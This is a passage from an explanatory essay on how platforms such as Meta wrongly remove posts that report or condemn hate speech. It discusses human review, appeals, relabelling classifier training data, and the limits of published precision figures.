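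| None | 533 | 1,600 |
| Reviewers right 90% of the time | 197 | 1,576 |
| Reviewers right 70% of the time | 272 | 1,528 |

In both examples with review, 160 of the wrongful removals are posts without any cue, so no reviewer sees them. A longer list of cues would catch some of these posts but would also send more hateful posts to reviewers.

The wampum belt case suggests that 90% is optimistic for difficult posts. Reviewers would do better if they saw the whole post and the message it replies to, and if they answered the annotators' questions about source and stance. Their answers would also give the platform a reason for each decision.

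A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because two people who have the same guidance and can't see the same seven images will tend to be wrong about the same posts. Meta also didn't tell the second reviewer that the author had contested the first decision, since it thought knowing this would bias the review. The Oversight Board asked Meta to test whether telling reviewers would make them more accurate. The test would be easy to run, and it should include genuine hate speech to check that reviewers don't simply become more lenient.

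### Asking the author to clarify

A platform can also ask users what they meant before it removes a post. During 12 weeks in 2023, Meta warned users about 100 million posts that seemed to break its rules, and users deleted the post more than 20% of the time, according to the Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report*. The Board thinks this protects speech better, because people can rephrase a post instead of having it removed.

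That may be right, but the figure doesn't show how many people rephrased their posts and how many gave up, or how many of the 20 million or more deleted posts broke a rule. If an automated warning leads a woman to delete a post reporting her boss's remark, the effect is the same as a wrongful removal, but the platform won't count it as an error.

A more useful message would ask whether the author is repeating someone else's words, and let them name the source while the post stays up. People who want to spread prejudice will sometimes lie, so a reviewer should treat the answer as evidence rather than automatically exempt the post. The answer also has to reach someone who will read it. The wampum belt's creator had stated a purpose in the original post, and two reviewers still called it hate speech.

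In the Kenyan case, the Oversight Board recommended giving people a chance to correct posts that may violate the hateful conduct rule. It said Meta's information on how well such prompts work was "still tentative".

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Appeals can restore posts, but they are a poor way to count errors, because a platform discovers a mistake this way only if the author appeals and the reviewer agrees:

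mistakes found = wrongful removals × share appealed × share of those appeals upheld

If users appeal 20% of the 533 wrongful removals and reviewers uphold 60% of those appeals, the platform finds 64 of its mistakes, or 12%. Some people don't know they can appeal, and others expect to lose. A victim may also not want to explain to a company why her account of abuse isn't itself abusive. In the wampum belt, Argentinian and Kenyan cases, the users did appeal, but lost. Without the Board, all three removals would have counted as correct in the appeal statistics.

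The share of appeals that succeed isn't an error rate either, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers Tumblr, lists 3,255 approved appeals, 2,960 rejected ones and 1,441 duplicates, so 43% succeeded. But some of the approved appeals changed a decision on an earlier report.

Appeals are more informative when people can say why they think the platform was wrong. The Oversight Board recommended this option in 2021, after Meta removed a meme criticising denial of the Armenian genocide. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), the option reached Facebook in August 2023 and Instagram that November. The Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024) reports that people made more than seven million appeals about hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of those people added context,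 and one in five of these said they had posted "to raise awareness".

That would be more than 1.1 million appeals in a month. It is the closest thing to a published count of disputed reports and condemnations, but it relies on people's own claims, some of which were surely mistaken or dishonest. The Board's total of seven million may also include appeals about other rules, since Meta puts that month's appeals at over 7.3 million and describes the option as "generic for any policy".

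Reviewers should handle these appeals first, since the post's author has already pointed out the likely mistake. The Board recommended this too, but Meta said in its report on the first half of 2025 that it was still assessing whether this was feasible.

### Correcting the labels

Restoring a wrongly removed post doesn't stop the system from removing the next one like it. Meta once added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a database of banned images, and its system then flagged the cartoon whenever anyone posted it. The Verge reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. According to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*, the Oversight Board still had to tell Meta to take the cartoon out of the database. The successful appeals should have been enough to prompt Meta to check whether the cartoon belonged there.

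When a classifier wrongly removes a post that reports or condemns prejudice, the post's training label should be changed to say so, and similar posts should be added to the training data. In the wampum belt case, Meta said its reviewers marked content only as violating or non-violating, so it couldn't automatically collect examples of permitted counterspeech. If the artist's post is relabelled only as "non-violating", engineers can't find it when they want to test the classifier on condemnations.

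Successful appeals also shouldn't be the only source of corrections, because they come from people who were willing to argue and whose posts a reviewer could recognise as harmless. The operator should also ask trained people to relabel a random sample of removals. In the example, 25% of the 2,133 removals were wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about 125 mistakes, nearly twice as many as the appeals found. Many of the people whose posts were wrongly removed would never have appealed.

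The platform needs to save each removed post with its context and score. In 2021 Meta told the Board that it kept classifiers' predictions for at least 90 days. The Kenyan comment took five months to restore, so a prediction kept for only 90 days would have been deleted by then.

The Oversight Board has started to address training data directly. In a 2026 decision about hateful emojis that Meta had wrongly left up, it told the company to audit the data behind its automated systems and regularly add examples of emojis. The data needs the same auditing and updating for posts that condemn prejudice. Otherwise, corrections that help a classifier catch more hateful posts may also lead it to flag more posts that object to hate.

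### What the published error rates cover

Meta has published more about its mistakes since January 2025, when it loosened its rules and cut back automated enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. By the next report, the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis. But as Social Media Today points out, a company that enforces its rules less will make fewer mistakes anyway. If it removes half as many posts with the same accuracy, its wrongful removals will fall by half.

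Precision is more informative because it doesn't automatically improve when the company removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced that quarter, but 0.1% of just one hundred billion is 100 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

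These figures cover everything Meta removes, including hate speech, nudity and drugs, so they don't show how often it wrongly removes posts that report or condemn prejudice. Overall precision can also be high when a platform wrongly removes most posts of a rare kind. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in a day, 900 of them wrongly. Its precision would be 91% even if those 900 included all 100 posts in which users described racism, a false positive rate of 100% for such posts.

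Precision also depends on the people who check the removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples removed content and has people label each item as violating or not. Two people may check an item, and a third may settle disagreements. This catches careless errors, but if the rules require removing quotations whose purpose is unclear, all three will count the removal of a bare quotation as correct.

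Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how much content the company acted on as hateful conduct, how much of it people appealed and how much Meta restored. It has no separate measure for posts that fall under an exception. In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the results of its internal accuracy audits for hate speech in a form comparable across languages. According to the Board, Meta had still not shared the data by June 2026, although it had launched a first version of a new measurement system.

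Error rates may differ greatly between languages. *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent*, an essay from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, says Meta employees revealed in 2024 that automated systems were removing harmless Arabic posts while flagging almost nothing in Hebrew. The essay makes a political argument and gives no error rates, but a worldwide average would hide such a difference.

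The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The law doesn't require a breakdown by kind of post, so a platform can comply without revealing how often it removes posts that condemn hate.

Meta could produce part of the missing figure by having the people who already check its samples also record the source of any hostile words and the author's stance toward them. It could then publish the share of its wrongful removals that were posts reporting or condemning prejudice. To learn what share of all such posts it removes, it would also have to sample posts it left up.
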